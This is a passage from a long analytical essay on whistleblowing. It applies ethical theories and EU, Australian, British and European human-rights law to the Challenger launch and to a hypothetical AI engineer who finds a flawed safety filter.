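Going public was unlikely to stop the launch. A reporter would have had to understand the charts, check them and publish before morning, while NASA explained that its own experts had rejected them. Aldrich could have stopped the countdown himself. Thomas testified that he and his colleagues would not have launched below 53°F if they had known. But he said this after the accident, and headquarters had already accepted the seal problem in August.

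So if De George excused the engineers from waking the board, he would probably say they were permitted to go public that night but had no duty to. That seems right, but it also exposes a weakness in his theory, because exhausting the internal channels uses up the time that going public needs to work. A newspaper story still had time to make a difference in the autumn of 1985, when the engineers had not yet exhausted the channels, but it could do almost nothing by the time they nearly had.

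Going public in the autumn would have had its own drawback, because people might then have paid less attention to Boisjoly in January. Five shuttles flew safely between the team's first meeting and the Challenger launch, and each landing would have looked like proof that he was wrong.

### Davis's objections and the complicity theory

Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, thinks this kind of theory does not fit the facts. He describes three paradoxes, by which he means real inconsistencies between the theory of whistleblowing and what people know about it. First, De George treats the duty rather like a duty to rescue someone when the sacrifice is modest, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. Second, De George requires serious harm, but many whistleblowers reveal wrongdoing that threatens no such harm, or harm that has already happened. Third, whistleblowers seldom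 prevent the harm they report, so a duty that depends on a good chance of preventing it would almost never apply.

Boisjoly's testimony illustrates the difficulty, because many people count him as a whistleblower for what he told the Rogers Commission after the crew had died. Later defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and its model cases, including Challenger. They have a point here, since NASA planned to fly the shuttle again and an honest account of the seals could help protect the next crew.

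Davis's alternative bases the duty on complicity. An employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. These beliefs must be justified and true. She does not need to expect to prevent anything, and Davis does not separately require her to exhaust internal channels.

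Sincere technical disagreement is a problem for Davis's theory, because a mistaken judgement is not necessarily a moral wrong. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had had his say, and that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. If he was right, Thiokol made a terrible mistake, but under the theory he had no duty to expose it. A year later Boisjoly called the caucus an "unethical decision-making forum". He made both statements after the accident, so knowing the outcome does not explain the difference. An engineer applying the theory at 11 p.m. would have had to choose between these two views of the caucus immediately.

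Misreporting the dispute was a clearer wrong that night. Kilminster's written recommendation referred to an "engineering assessment". Boisjoly says the caucus made no such assessment and calls the statement a lie. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Rogers Commission, told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Even if Thiokol's managers reached their decision honestly, it could still have been wrong to hide the argument from the people launching the shuttle and the people inside it. On this reading, Davis's theory gives the engineers a duty to correct the record, which was a smaller task than stopping the launch and did not require them to prove anything about O-rings.

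Some more recent philosophical work holds that silence can be complicity when a person is obliged to tell others that they are acting wrongly. Boisjoly plainly met that obligation towards his own managers. The silence after Reinartz's question is harder to excuse, because NASA took it for agreement. But an engineer who answered would have contradicted four of his executives in front of a major customer, minutes after they had shut him out of the decision.

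Both theories are awkward to turn into rules. Taken literally, De George's theory lets an engineer go public after losing an argument about a lethal risk even if her evidence would not convince an impartial observer, because he requires such evidence only for a duty to go public. Davis's requirement that the belief be true may be reasonable in a theory of what people ought to do, but as a condition of legal protection it would leave a careful engineer unprotected whenever she turned out to be wrong.

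### Whether the duty survives

Defenders of requiring employees to exhaust internal channels first often appeal to loyalty, but their argument is better when it rests more on candour than on obedience. Ebeling and Boisjoly wrote bluntly because they were writing to colleagues, and engineers who expect to see their memos in a newspaper may write fewer of them. Joshua Achiam argued similarly against the "Right to Warn" letter, predicting that product teams would shut safety staff out of meetings.

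An internal argument can also correct mistakes. Lund testified that Mulloy's objections made him wonder what he had missed. During the caucus, managers brought up tests in which an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. The tests didn't address the engineers' fear that a cold ring would not seal in the first place, but in another dispute such evidence could show that the alarm was false. Arguing internally first is also fairer, because an accusation of gambling with astronauts' lives is hard to take back and the accused should have a chance to answer it. Mason and Lund remembered the caucus as a rational discussion that ended in a judgement call.

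Critics reply that internal channels take time and often achieve nothing, as Thiokol's seal team found. Their most serious objection is that managers decide which concerns get passed up. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Mulloy thought the issue belonged at his own level and had already been resolved. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard about the concern twice and told neither Aldrich nor Moore, because Aldrich was not in his reporting channel. An engineer could have taken every step open to her inside Thiokol and still have depended on these three men to pass on her concern.

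This reply justifies narrowing the duty to try internal channels first, but not abolishing it. The engineers owed Thiokol and NASA a serious attempt to reach someone who could stop the launch, though they did not have to go through every level of management, especially at midnight. European Union and Australian law partly reflect this limit by making exceptions for imminent danger. But calling a newspaper under such an exception would have helped the crew less than calling Aldrich.

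The hypothetical engineer at the AI company has six weeks, so she can avoid the position the Thiokol engineers were in. She can ask in the first week who will approve the release and whether that person has seen her test results. If her manager won't tell her, she will still have five weeks to find another route.

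## European Union and Australian law

The European Union and Australia both use a deadline to help determine when a warning has failed and an employee may take her concern to the press. The deadline is not enough on its own, because someone must still judge what the recipient of the report did before the deadline. Unlike the "Right to Warn" letter, both laws require that an authority first have a chance to act, except in emergencies and a few other cases. This applies even if the company ignored the employee's report.

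### The conditions in Article 15

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. Member states had until December 2021 to write its rules into national law, and they may give whistleblowers more protection than it requires. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. An employee may use that channel first or go straight to a competent authority, which is a body her country has chosen to receive such reports. The Directive protects her either way if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the Directive covered it.

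Going public is harder. Article 15 protects a public disclosure if any one of these conditions holds:

1. She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would bring a risk of retaliation or have a low prospect of getting the breach dealt with.

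Only the first is a failure condition in the ordinary sense, and it depends on two sets of time limits. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days run out, so silence delays the deadline by at most a week. An authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, but it can take six months in "duly justified cases". The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention complex subjects that may need a lengthy investigation (European Union, 2019). A dispute about the safeguards on an AI model could easily be such a subject.

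The EU Whistleblower Directive sets deadlines for giving feedback on a report, but Article 15 uses them as deadlines for action. Feedback means information about the action "envisaged or taken" and the reasons for it, so an authority could meet its deadline by writing that it plans an inspection. A plan alone does not seem to count as appropriate action, but a serious investigation that is still running probably does, even though the danger remains.

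An internal report alone never satisfies the first condition. The employee must have reported "internally and externally, or directly externally", so three months of silence from her company only give her a reason to go to an authority, whose own time limit then starts. Article 15 is slightly unclear about which deadline applies to someone who has reported to both. It refers to the company's deadline "or" the authority's, so she might argue that the earlier one is enough. On that reading, an employee could report to an authority a week before her company's deadline expired and call a journalist a week later, which would make the external report a formality. A cautious employee should therefore wait for the authority's deadline.

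The employee also has to choose the right authority. NEIWA (2026), a network of the national authorities that handle whistleblowing, reports that in some member states people who go directly to the police or a prosecutor instead of using a designated channel have no legal protection. An authority that receives a report outside its remit must pass it to the competent one, but this helps only if the employee first reported to a recognised body.

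Article 15 does not affect national laws that specifically protect people who give information directly to the press. An employee in a country with such a law may not need to meet any of the three conditions.

### How "and/or" became "and"

The European Commission's April 2018 draft was more generous. Ó Fathaigh (2018), in *European Commission*, summarises it as protecting someone who had first reported "internally and/or externally" without getting appropriate action in time. On a natural reading, the "or" would have let an employee go to the press if she had reported only to her company and it had failed to act. The text adopted in October 2019 removed that option.

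The wording changed during negotiations between the EU's institutions. In a note on the compromise text, the Council of the European Union (2019) said member states should encourage employees to report internally first because internal reports help to resolve risks early and prevent "unjustified reputational damage, which may result from public disclosure". The European Parliament (2019) adopted its position on 16 April. The vote was 591 to 29, with 33 abstentions, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* by the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups.

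The Council was explaining the order of internal and external reports, not the change from "or" to "and". But a concern for reputations would explain both, since a false alarm does much less harm to a company if it goes to an authority than if it appears in a newspaper.

The change burdens an employee less than it might seem to, because she can report to her company and an authority on the same day. The change matters most to someone who trusts the internal channel, waits three months for an answer, and only then learns that the law requires a second wait.

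### Whether a dismissal counts

If the company dismisses her concern, the employee still has to go to an authority. The case is harder when the authority dismisses the concern. Suppose the engineer reports the faulty filter to an authority, which writes ten weeks later that it has closed the case.

Article 5 defines "follow-up" as any action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach. Its examples include "the closure of the procedure", but an authority that defends its response by pointing to a closed file has not necessarily done enough, because Article 15 requires *appropriate* action. Under recital 79, whether action was appropriate is judged objectively, based on the authority's duties to assess whether the allegations are accurate and to end any possible breach.

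The result therefore depends on why the authority closed the case. Under the recital, the authority failed if nobody read her test results, because it then did not properly assess the breach, or if it confirmed the breach and did nothing about it. If it found the breach clearly minor and gave its reasons, closing the case could be an appropriate response, and she would not be free to go public.

The law is much less clear if the authority tested the filter carefully and wrongly concluded that there was no breach. The recital refers to cases where "the breach remains unaddressed", which favours the engineer if she can later prove a breach, but it also emphasises assessing the allegations, which favours the authority because it did assess them. A national court would have to choose between these readings, and it would probably hesitate to overrule a specialist body that had investigated the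 report and explained its conclusion.

The second and third conditions protect anyone who has "reasonable grounds to believe" that they hold, but the first omits those words. Read literally, it protects the engineer only if the authority actually took no appropriate action. If the authority had been testing the model for weeks without telling her, it would have broken its duty to give feedback, but she could still lose her protection. It is odd for a law to excuse a reasonable mistake about a danger to the public but not one about what officials are doing in private. A court could avoid the problem by reading reasonable belief into the first condition, but an employee can't count on that.

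The authorities that receive these reports are not sure of the standard either. NEIWA complains that there is no clear guidance on what it means to follow up on a report. If the authorities don't know what they have to do, an employee will struggle to tell whether they have done it.

### The exceptions

Under the danger exception, an employee may go public without reporting to anyone first. Article 15 gives two examples, an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage, and recital 80 adds harm to a person's physical integrity. The danger must be "imminent or manifest", so the exception could cover a danger that is obvious but still some way off.

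The exception for retaliation and low prospects concerns external reports, meaning reports to an authority. An engineer who expects her manager to fire her for reporting internally does not meet it for that reason alone, since she can go to an authority instead. To go public under this exception, she needs a reason to think that an external report would also risk retaliation or have little prospect of getting the breach addressed. Article 15 mentions cases where someone may hide or destroy evidence, or where the authority is colluding with the company or involved in the breach.

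She might argue that an authority with no AI specialists also offers a low prospect of success. The wording leaves some room for this, because collusion and lost evidence are only examples. But the low prospect must come from "the particular circumstances of the case", so a general belief that regulators don't understand AI would not be enough. She would have a stronger argument if she showed that this authority could not test this filter.

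If an employee meets any of the conditions, neither her confidentiality agreement nor trade secret law can be used against her, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If her employer then harms her, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. No contract can waive these rights. The protection does not extend to what the European Union calls "superfluous information". The engineer could probably reveal that the filter fails and that her company knew, but she would struggle to justify publishing the trick that defeats it.

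### Breaches of the AI Act

The Directive covers only breaches of certain laws, most of which are listed in an annex. The EU has added some newer laws to the annex, such as the 2023 regulation on crypto-assets. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own clause instead. This clause, Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

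*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Directive covers reports about the AI Act. Before then, the Directive protected an AI company's employee only if her concern also fell into an area already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

The Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). For about eight months, employees could report AI Act breaches through this official channel but could not be sure that the law protected them for doing so, and their main safeguard was confidentiality.

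The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 working days whether the case belongs to it. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous.

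A report to the AI Office should count as an external report under Article 15, though the Directive does not fully settle the question. It defines a competent authority as a national one, but Article 6 protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". The sensible reading is that an engineer may go public if the AI Office fails to act, just as she could if a national authority failed to act. To be safe, she could send her report to both.

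The tool may accept a wider range of reports than the Directive protects people for making. The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as covering "harmful practices or suspected infringements", which could suggest that a practice need only be harmful. But the Directive protects a person who reports a *breach*, meaning something that is unlawful or defeats the object or purpose of the rules.

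The second half of that definition covers some conduct that looks lawful. Suppose the AI Act requires the engineer's company to assess whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. The company tests only single-message requests because it knows that requests split across several messages get through. It has done an assessment, but arguably in a way that defeats the requirement's purpose. If no rule deals with the danger, the Directive does not protect the engineer for reporting it, however serious it is.

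Two rules in the Directive soften this limit. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covers her information, so she should not lose its protection over an honest and sensible mistake about the AI Act. She also doesn't have to wait for the release, because the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". Still, NEIWA says that people often can't tell whether a concern falls within the Directive, and that this discourages or delays reports. An engineer who knows a lot about filters but little about EU law could easily have this difficulty.

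### The 2026 evaluations

The Commission was evaluating the Directive in the spring of 2026. The submission from NEIWA, a network of national authorities, recommends a wider scope, tougher sanctions, better support for whistleblowers and a duty to accept anonymous reports. None of its recommendations would change Article 15, which covers public disclosure. It warns that too much emphasis on internal channels can delay the exposure of serious wrongdoing, but it recommends easier access to authorities rather than to the press, perhaps because NEIWA's members are authorities themselves.

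The EESC, which consulted 84 organisations, says that Article 15 protects public disclosures "only if no action follows internal and external reports", or if there is an imminent danger. This summary is stricter than the law. The internal report is optional, a disclosure can also be protected if the action taken was not appropriate, and there is another exception for a risk of retaliation or a low prospect that the breach will be addressed. If a committee that evaluates the Directive can summarise it this way, a company may do the same on its intranet, and an employee who reads that summary may easily conclude that she has fewer rights than she does.

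### Section 1317AAD of Australia's Corporations Act

The Australian Government's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) protects current and former employees of companies, among others. Section 1317AAD has two routes to the public, one ordinary and one for emergencies. The ordinary route has seven conditions, which AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) sets out in full:

1. The employee has already reported the same information to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, to the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, or to another authority named in regulations.
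2. At least 90 days have passed since that report.
3. She does not have reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is taking, or has taken, action to address the matter.
4. She has reasonable grounds to believe that going further would be in the public interest.
5. After the 90 days, she has told the authority in writing that she intends to make a public interest disclosure, with enough detail to identify her earlier report.
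6. She discloses the information to a journalist or a member of a federal, state or territory parliament.
7. She reveals no more than is necessary to inform that person of the misconduct.

The Act also protects a report to the company, but such a report does not start the 90-day period, so an engineer who spends two months arguing with her managers would still have to wait the full 90 days.

The third condition is the Australian test for whether a report has failed. It is easier to meet than the EU test when the employee has heard nothing, but harder when she has seen a weak response. The Australian test depends on what she has reason to believe, while the EU test depends on what actually happened. If ASIC is investigating but nothing has reached her to suggest it, she can still go public. The Australian condition also refers to "action", while the Directive refers to "appropriate action".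 If ASIC tells her that it has asked the company for documents, she has reason to believe that it is acting, so she does not meet the condition even if she thinks the request is badly inadequate.

Under section 1317AAD too, it is unclear whether a reasoned dismissal counts as action. Suppose ASIC writes that it has considered the engineer's report and will not pursue it. ASIC could say that considering the report was action. She could answer that a decision to do nothing is not action "to address the matters" she raised. Her answer seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the section has nothing like recital 79 to support it.

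The Act is also stricter about whom an employee may tell and how much. It defines a journalist as someone working professionally for a newspaper, magazine, broadcaster or similar online service. The EU's definition of public disclosure includes posts on social media, but section 1317AAD would not protect such a post or a leak to a campaign group. Because the limit on information is a condition of protection, an employee who discloses too much could lose her protection altogether, whereas under the Directive she seems to lose it only for the unnecessary part.

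The Australian law is broader in scope, though, in a way that matters for AI. It covers conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system" and lists this separately from criminal offences and breaches of particular Acts. An employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect such a danger does not have to identify a law that her company has broken. Releasing a dangerous model could qualify even if it was legal.

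The weakness is that the engineer must report this danger to ASIC, APRA or another named authority. ASIC and APRA regulate companies and banks, and may well decide that a filter against biological weapons is not their responsibility. If they do nothing for 90 days, she will have met the conditions for going public, but nobody competent will have checked her results, which was a large part of the reason for requiring her to report to an authority first.

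An employee using the emergency route need not wait 90 days or consider whether anyone is acting on her report. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns "a substantial and imminent danger" to someone's health or safety or to the natural environment. She must still have reported to the authority first and told it in writing that she intends to make an emergency disclosure. The Act sets no minimum gap between these steps, so she could in principle complete them all in one day. Unlike the Directive, the Act has no exception for an authority that is colluding with the company.

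### The engineer's dates

Suppose the engineer sends her results to her company on 7 September 2026, and the company plans to release the model six weeks later, on 19 October. If she works in the EU, the company has until 14 September to acknowledge her report and until 14 December, at the latest, to give her feedback. When she could go public by the ordinary route depends on when she first reports to an authority, assuming that the authority's time limit runs from the day it receives the report.

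| First report to an authority | EU wait ends (three months) | EU wait ends (six months) | Australian wait ends (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026, the same day as the company | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 | 6 December 2026 |
| 28 September 2026, after three weeks of silence | 28 December 2026 | 28 March 2027 | 27 December 2026 |
| 14 December 2026, after the company's full time limit under EU law | 14 March 2027 | 14 June 2027 | 14 March 2027 |

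Every date on which the employee could first go public falls after the release. Even if she reports to an authority on the first day, the model will have been available for about seven weeks before she can go public. If she gives her company all the time that EU law allows and the authority then takes six months, the model will have been available for 34 weeks. For the Australian waiting period to end on release day, she would have had to report the flaw on 21 July, nearly seven weeks before she wrote up her tests.

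The ordinary routes can still help after the release, because a newspaper story in December might push the company to repair a filter left broken since October. But to warn the public before the release, she will almost certainly need an exception for danger.

On 7 September, her case for going public is debatable. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, and her managers have six weeks to fix it. In the EU, she could argue that the danger is already manifest and that some of the damage would be irreversible, because withdrawing the model wouldn't take back instructions that someone had already copied. An Australian engineer would have to show that the danger was imminent, which is hard to do when the release is six weeks away. By 16 October, with the release three days off and no reply from anyone, both engineers would have a much stronger case.

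The Australian engineer could use the emergency route that Friday only if she had also reported to ASIC or another listed authority. In the EU, Article 15 doesn't require an earlier report in an emergency, but one would help the engineer show that she had acted reasonably. In both places she has good reason to send her results to an authority on 7 September, when she sends them to her company, and the authority might also get the filter fixed.

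## British law and the European Court of Human Rights

British whistleblowing law sets no waiting period before an employee goes public, and neither does the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In both systems, a judge looks back at the whole case and decides whether the employee deserved protection when she went public. She may be protected even if she did so within weeks of an ignored internal report, whereas EU law usually requires her to report to an authority as well and wait three months or more. But she won't know whether she is protected until a judge has ruled, which can take years.

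### The two tests in section 43G

Britain's rules date from the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. Lord Borrie, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, said the law would protect workers who suspected wrongdoing "provided they raise the matter in a responsible and reasonable way" (quoted in Brightmine's *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*).

The rules are now in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. It has simpler sections for reports to an employer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has listed for the purpose. Section 43G covers disclosures to anyone else, including a newspaper.

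The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The Act calls this the "relevant failure", a term that does not refer to a failed report. It can be something that has not happened yet, according to the definition used by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. Lord Borrie gave dangers to health and safety as an example, so the engineer who found the faulty filter would not have to name a law her company had broken.

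Section 43G then has four conditions, and the engineer must meet all of them:

1. She reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. She does not disclose it for personal gain.
3. At least one of three preconditions holds.
4. It is reasonable for her to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

The simplest of the three preconditions is that the employee has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person. Alternatively, she can rely on a reasonable belief that her employer will harm her for reporting to either of them. If the government has listed no prescribed person for her kind of concern, she can also rely on a reasonable belief that someone is likely to hide or destroy evidence once she tells her employer.

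The precondition about an earlier report requires only that the engineer made one, which she did when she sent her test results to her manager. There is no minimum wait and the employer's answer doesn't matter, so she would still meet the precondition if she telephoned a newspaper that afternoon. Her later disclosure can also include what the company did or failed to do about the report, because the Act still treats the two disclosures as substantially the same information.

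But the precondition only gets her to the fourth condition, reasonableness. An employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes, must consider six matters in particular:

- who received the information
- how serious the relevant failure is
- whether it is continuing or likely to happen in the future
- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else
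- what the employer or prescribed person did about the earlier report, or might reasonably be expected to have done
- whether the worker, if she reported to her employer, followed any procedure it had authorised.

The fifth matter is the closest British law comes to a test for whether an internal report has failed. The engineer meets the precondition in every row of this table, but her chances of protection vary widely from row to row.

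| What the engineer has received | Earlier report made? | Does the company's response help her show that going public was reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic acknowledgement, one day after her report | Yes | Probably not, because nobody could expect the company to retest the filter in a day |
| Nothing more after five weeks, with the release a week away | Yes | Probably |
| "Closed, not a priority", without reasons | Yes | Probably, though a tribunal might expect her to ask for reasons if she has time |
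| Results showing that a second filter catches split requests | Yes | No, unless she has good grounds to doubt the results |
| An admission that the filter fails, with a repair two months after the release | Yes | Unclear, because the tribunal would have to decide whether a reasonable company would delay the release |

The "Right to Warn" letter and EU law also leave open the hard case in the last row, but section 43G at least lets the tribunal consider it directly. The tribunal could compare the company's plan with what a reasonable company would have done about the same report.

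The Act is less clear about action that the worker doesn't know about, such as a repair that another team has already begun. The fifth matter refers to action the employer "has taken", which seems to include such a repair. But the tribunal has to decide whether it was reasonable for the worker to speak, and she could act only on what she knew. Although the Act does not guarantee it, a fair tribunal would give the repair little weight, especially if she had asked about progress and received no answer.

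Her choice of recipient also matters more than under a rule that treats all outsiders alike. Section 43G would cover a disclosure to either an independent biosecurity expert or a newspaper, but a tribunal would probably be more willing to find the disclosure to the expert reasonable, because the expert could check her tests without showing the public how to get past the filter.

### Payment and motive

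In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer had sold a journalist information about the prison. The European Court of Human Rights decided the case under the Convention, not section 43G. According to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), a summary by the Court's staff, the judges did not treat the officer's disclosure as whistleblowing because the public interest was not the officer's only concern. They found no violation of the right to freedom of expression. Section 43G would also have been an obstacle for the officer, because it excludes disclosures for personal gain.

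The 1998 Act originally required workers to act in good faith, but Parliament removed that condition from sections 43G and 43H in 2013. An engineer who resents her manager can now meet the conditions of those sections if she reasonably believes what she says, isn't seeking personal gain and acts reasonably. The change makes sense for safety concerns because her resentment doesn't affect whether the filter works.

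### Exceptionally serious failures

Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* removes the three preconditions when the relevant failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker doesn't have to report to anyone first, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. She must still reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and the disclosure must be reasonable and not for personal gain.

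Northern Ireland has a parallel rule, and the official guidance *Dismissing employees* explains that a tribunal decides, as a question of fact, whether the failure is exceptionally serious. The worker's reasonable belief is not enough. The engineer therefore takes a risk if she relies on her own view, even though a filter that lets users get help with biological weapons sounds exceptionally serious. If a second filter turned out to catch nearly all the requests, the company would argue that the danger had never been that serious.

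Even if the tribunal accepted that the failure was serious enough, the company could ask why she called a newspaper before telling anyone able to stop the release. Section 43H requires the tribunal to pay particular attention to who received the disclosure. Since she has already reported to her manager, she would do better to argue first under section 43G, where seriousness is one consideration among several.

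### The Guja criteria

At the European Court of Human Rights, the employee's claim is against the state, and she usually brings it after national courts have refused to protect her or have punished her themselves. The Court decides whether the firing, fine or other penalty was a disproportionate interference with her freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the Convention protects. Its judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) introduced six criteria for disclosures of confidential information from work:

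1. whether the employee had other channels for the disclosure
2. the public interest in the information
3. whether the information was authentic
4. the harm to the employer
5. whether the employee acted in good faith
6. how severe the penalty was.

The Court examines each criterion separately, ranks none above the others, and then weighs them together. A strong public interest can therefore help an employee whose choice of channel is debatable, and a severe penalty can count against the state.

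The first criterion resembles a requirement to exhaust other channels before going public. An employee should normally report to a superior or another competent body, and disclose to the public only as a last resort, when anything else is "clearly impracticable". In two cases, the Court found no whistleblowing because the employee knew about an internal channel but did not use it and could not give a convincing reason.

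The Court listed exceptions to this order in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). An employee may report externally first if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of her employer's activity. The Court uses "external reporting" for newspapers as well as authorities, so when it approves external reporting, it does not necessarily approve going to the press.

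### When another internal report is pointless

Iacob Guja went to the press without reporting internally. He headed the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, which was investigating four police officers for ill-treating and unlawfully detaining suspects. The officers wrote to senior politicians asking for protection. In June 2002 Vadim Mişin, the deputy speaker of parliament, forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General and asked in a note whether the Deputy Prosecutor General was "fighting crime or the police". The office later dropped the case.

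In January 2003 Guja gave a newspaper Mişin's note and a second letter, which showed that one of the officers had a previous conviction. The office fired Guja in March. Moldova argued that he should have gone to his superiors and then to parliament, and that the information was not urgent.

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. Neither Moldovan law nor the office's rules gave employees a procedure for reporting wrongdoing, so Guja could have reported only to his superiors. The Prosecutor General had known about Mişin's intervention for about six months, had shown no sign of responding, and seemed to have given in to it. The government also gave no satisfactory evidence that going to parliament or any other alternative would have worked. The Court held that even disclosure to a newspaper could be justified in those circumstances.

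The six months mattered because they showed that the person who should have acted already knew about the problem and had done nothing. If Guja had reported it to him, he would have learned only that one of his employees objected. The six months were not a deadline, because nobody had sent a report that started one.

According to *Guja* (2018), a case summary, Guja's employer reinstated him after the judgment but then fired him again, and the Court found a second violation.

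Brigitte Heinisch was a nurse in a care home for the elderly, and her employer was a company mostly owned by the state of Berlin. From January 2003 to October 2004, she and her colleagues regularly told managers that there were too few staff and that the records of care were inadequate, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011). A health insurer's review board inspected the home and found serious shortcomings in its care. After the company rejected the staff's complaints, Heinisch filed a criminal complaint, and the company fired her without notice.

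The Court found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and later cited her case as an example of an unreliable or ineffective internal channel. Her managers had heard the same concern for 21 months, and outside inspectors had also found serious problems. Another complaint would have given the company little new information and no new reason to act.

*Guja* and *Heinisch* together suggest a test for when a rejection ends the duty to report internally, though the Court has not put it in these words. Another internal report is pointless if the people with power to fix the problem already know the important facts and have shown that they won't act. This matters more than how many times the employee has reported. If the engineer's manager writes "closed, not a priority" without showing the results to the person who approves the release, reporting to the approver could still work.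 If the approver has read the results and refuses to act, sending them again to the manager or a hotline would achieve little, though the board might still be worth trying.

Heinisch reported to the criminal authorities rather than the public. The Court counted it in her favour that she had not gone straight to the media to attract as much attention as possible. It contrasted her with an employee of Croatia's national oil company who had accused managers of fraud in the press, and whose claim it had rejected as inadmissible. *Heinisch* is therefore good authority for going to a regulator or prosecutor after repeated rejections, but weaker authority for going to a newspaper.

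### The duty to check first

A doctor at a public hospital in Liechtenstein suspected that a colleague had killed several patients by active euthanasia. He reported his suspicion to the criminal authorities, and the hospital fired him. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that he believed his accusation and that it concerned a matter of great public interest. But the Court found no violation of his right to freedom of expression, because the accusation was unfounded and he had not checked it as carefully as the circumstances allowed.

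The doctor lost because he had not checked his information, not because he had skipped the internal channel. The Court left open whether he had to try all the hospital's channels first. An employee who reports to an acceptable recipient can therefore still lose protection if she has not checked her information.

This requirement applies even to someone who reports to an authority whose job is to investigate accusations, because an accusation of killing patients can badly damage a colleague and a hospital before anyone disproves it. The reason is stronger for a public disclosure, which exposes the accused to everyone at once.

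Employees must try, as far as possible, to check their information before making it public. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Halet* that whistleblowers rarely know the full picture and should not lose protection only because their information later proves inaccurate. An employee who repeats a rumour without any evidence does not meet the duty to verify.

The hypothetical engineer ran the tests herself, so she has done more than repeat a rumour. She should still repeat them on the version the company plans to release, save the results and ask whether any other safeguard catches split requests. If the company ignores the question, she has checked as much as the circumstances allow. If she never asks, and one message to a colleague would have told her about a second filter, her position looks more like the doctor's.

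To meet the duty to verify, an employee may therefore have to ask questions inside her company even when the channel criterion doesn't require her to report there. Even if her managers won't fix the problem, a colleague may know something that shows she is wrong. Asking can be a useful check without being a formal report, and it needn't take months. If asking would probably lead someone to destroy the evidence, she should look for another way to check.

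Section 43G requires the worker to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, but it imposes no separate duty to verify it. A tribunal might well find the belief unreasonable if the worker could easily have checked the information and chose not to.

### Lawful conduct and Halet

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In May 2012 a French television programme used documents from another former PwC employee to show how the firm obtained favourable tax agreements for multinational companies. After seeing the programme, Halet contacted its journalist and later that year gave him 16 documents, including 14 tax returns. He had not used an internal channel, and he intended the documents for the public from the beginning.

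PwC fired Halet, and the Luxembourg courts convicted him of several offences and fined him €1,000. He lost again at the European Court of Human Rights in 2021. The court's Grand Chamber, a larger panel of 17 judges, reversed that result by twelve votes to five in February 2023 (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*).

The tax arrangements were legal in Luxembourg and part of PwC's normal business. The Grand Chamber therefore reasoned that Halet's superiors had no unlawful conduct to stop, so he had nothing to gain by alerting them. When a concern is about an employer's lawful, normal activity, an employee may have to report it outside the organisation to be effective, and may go to the media "where necessary". The reasoning is clear, but neither side seriously argued against it, because both had already accepted Halet's choice of channel.

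This could help some AI employees, because releasing powerful models is an AI company's normal business and much of what worries employees may be legal. An employee who thinks her company's whole approach to releases is reckless, and has confidential evidence of it, could cite *Halet* to argue that she need not first tell the executives who chose that approach.

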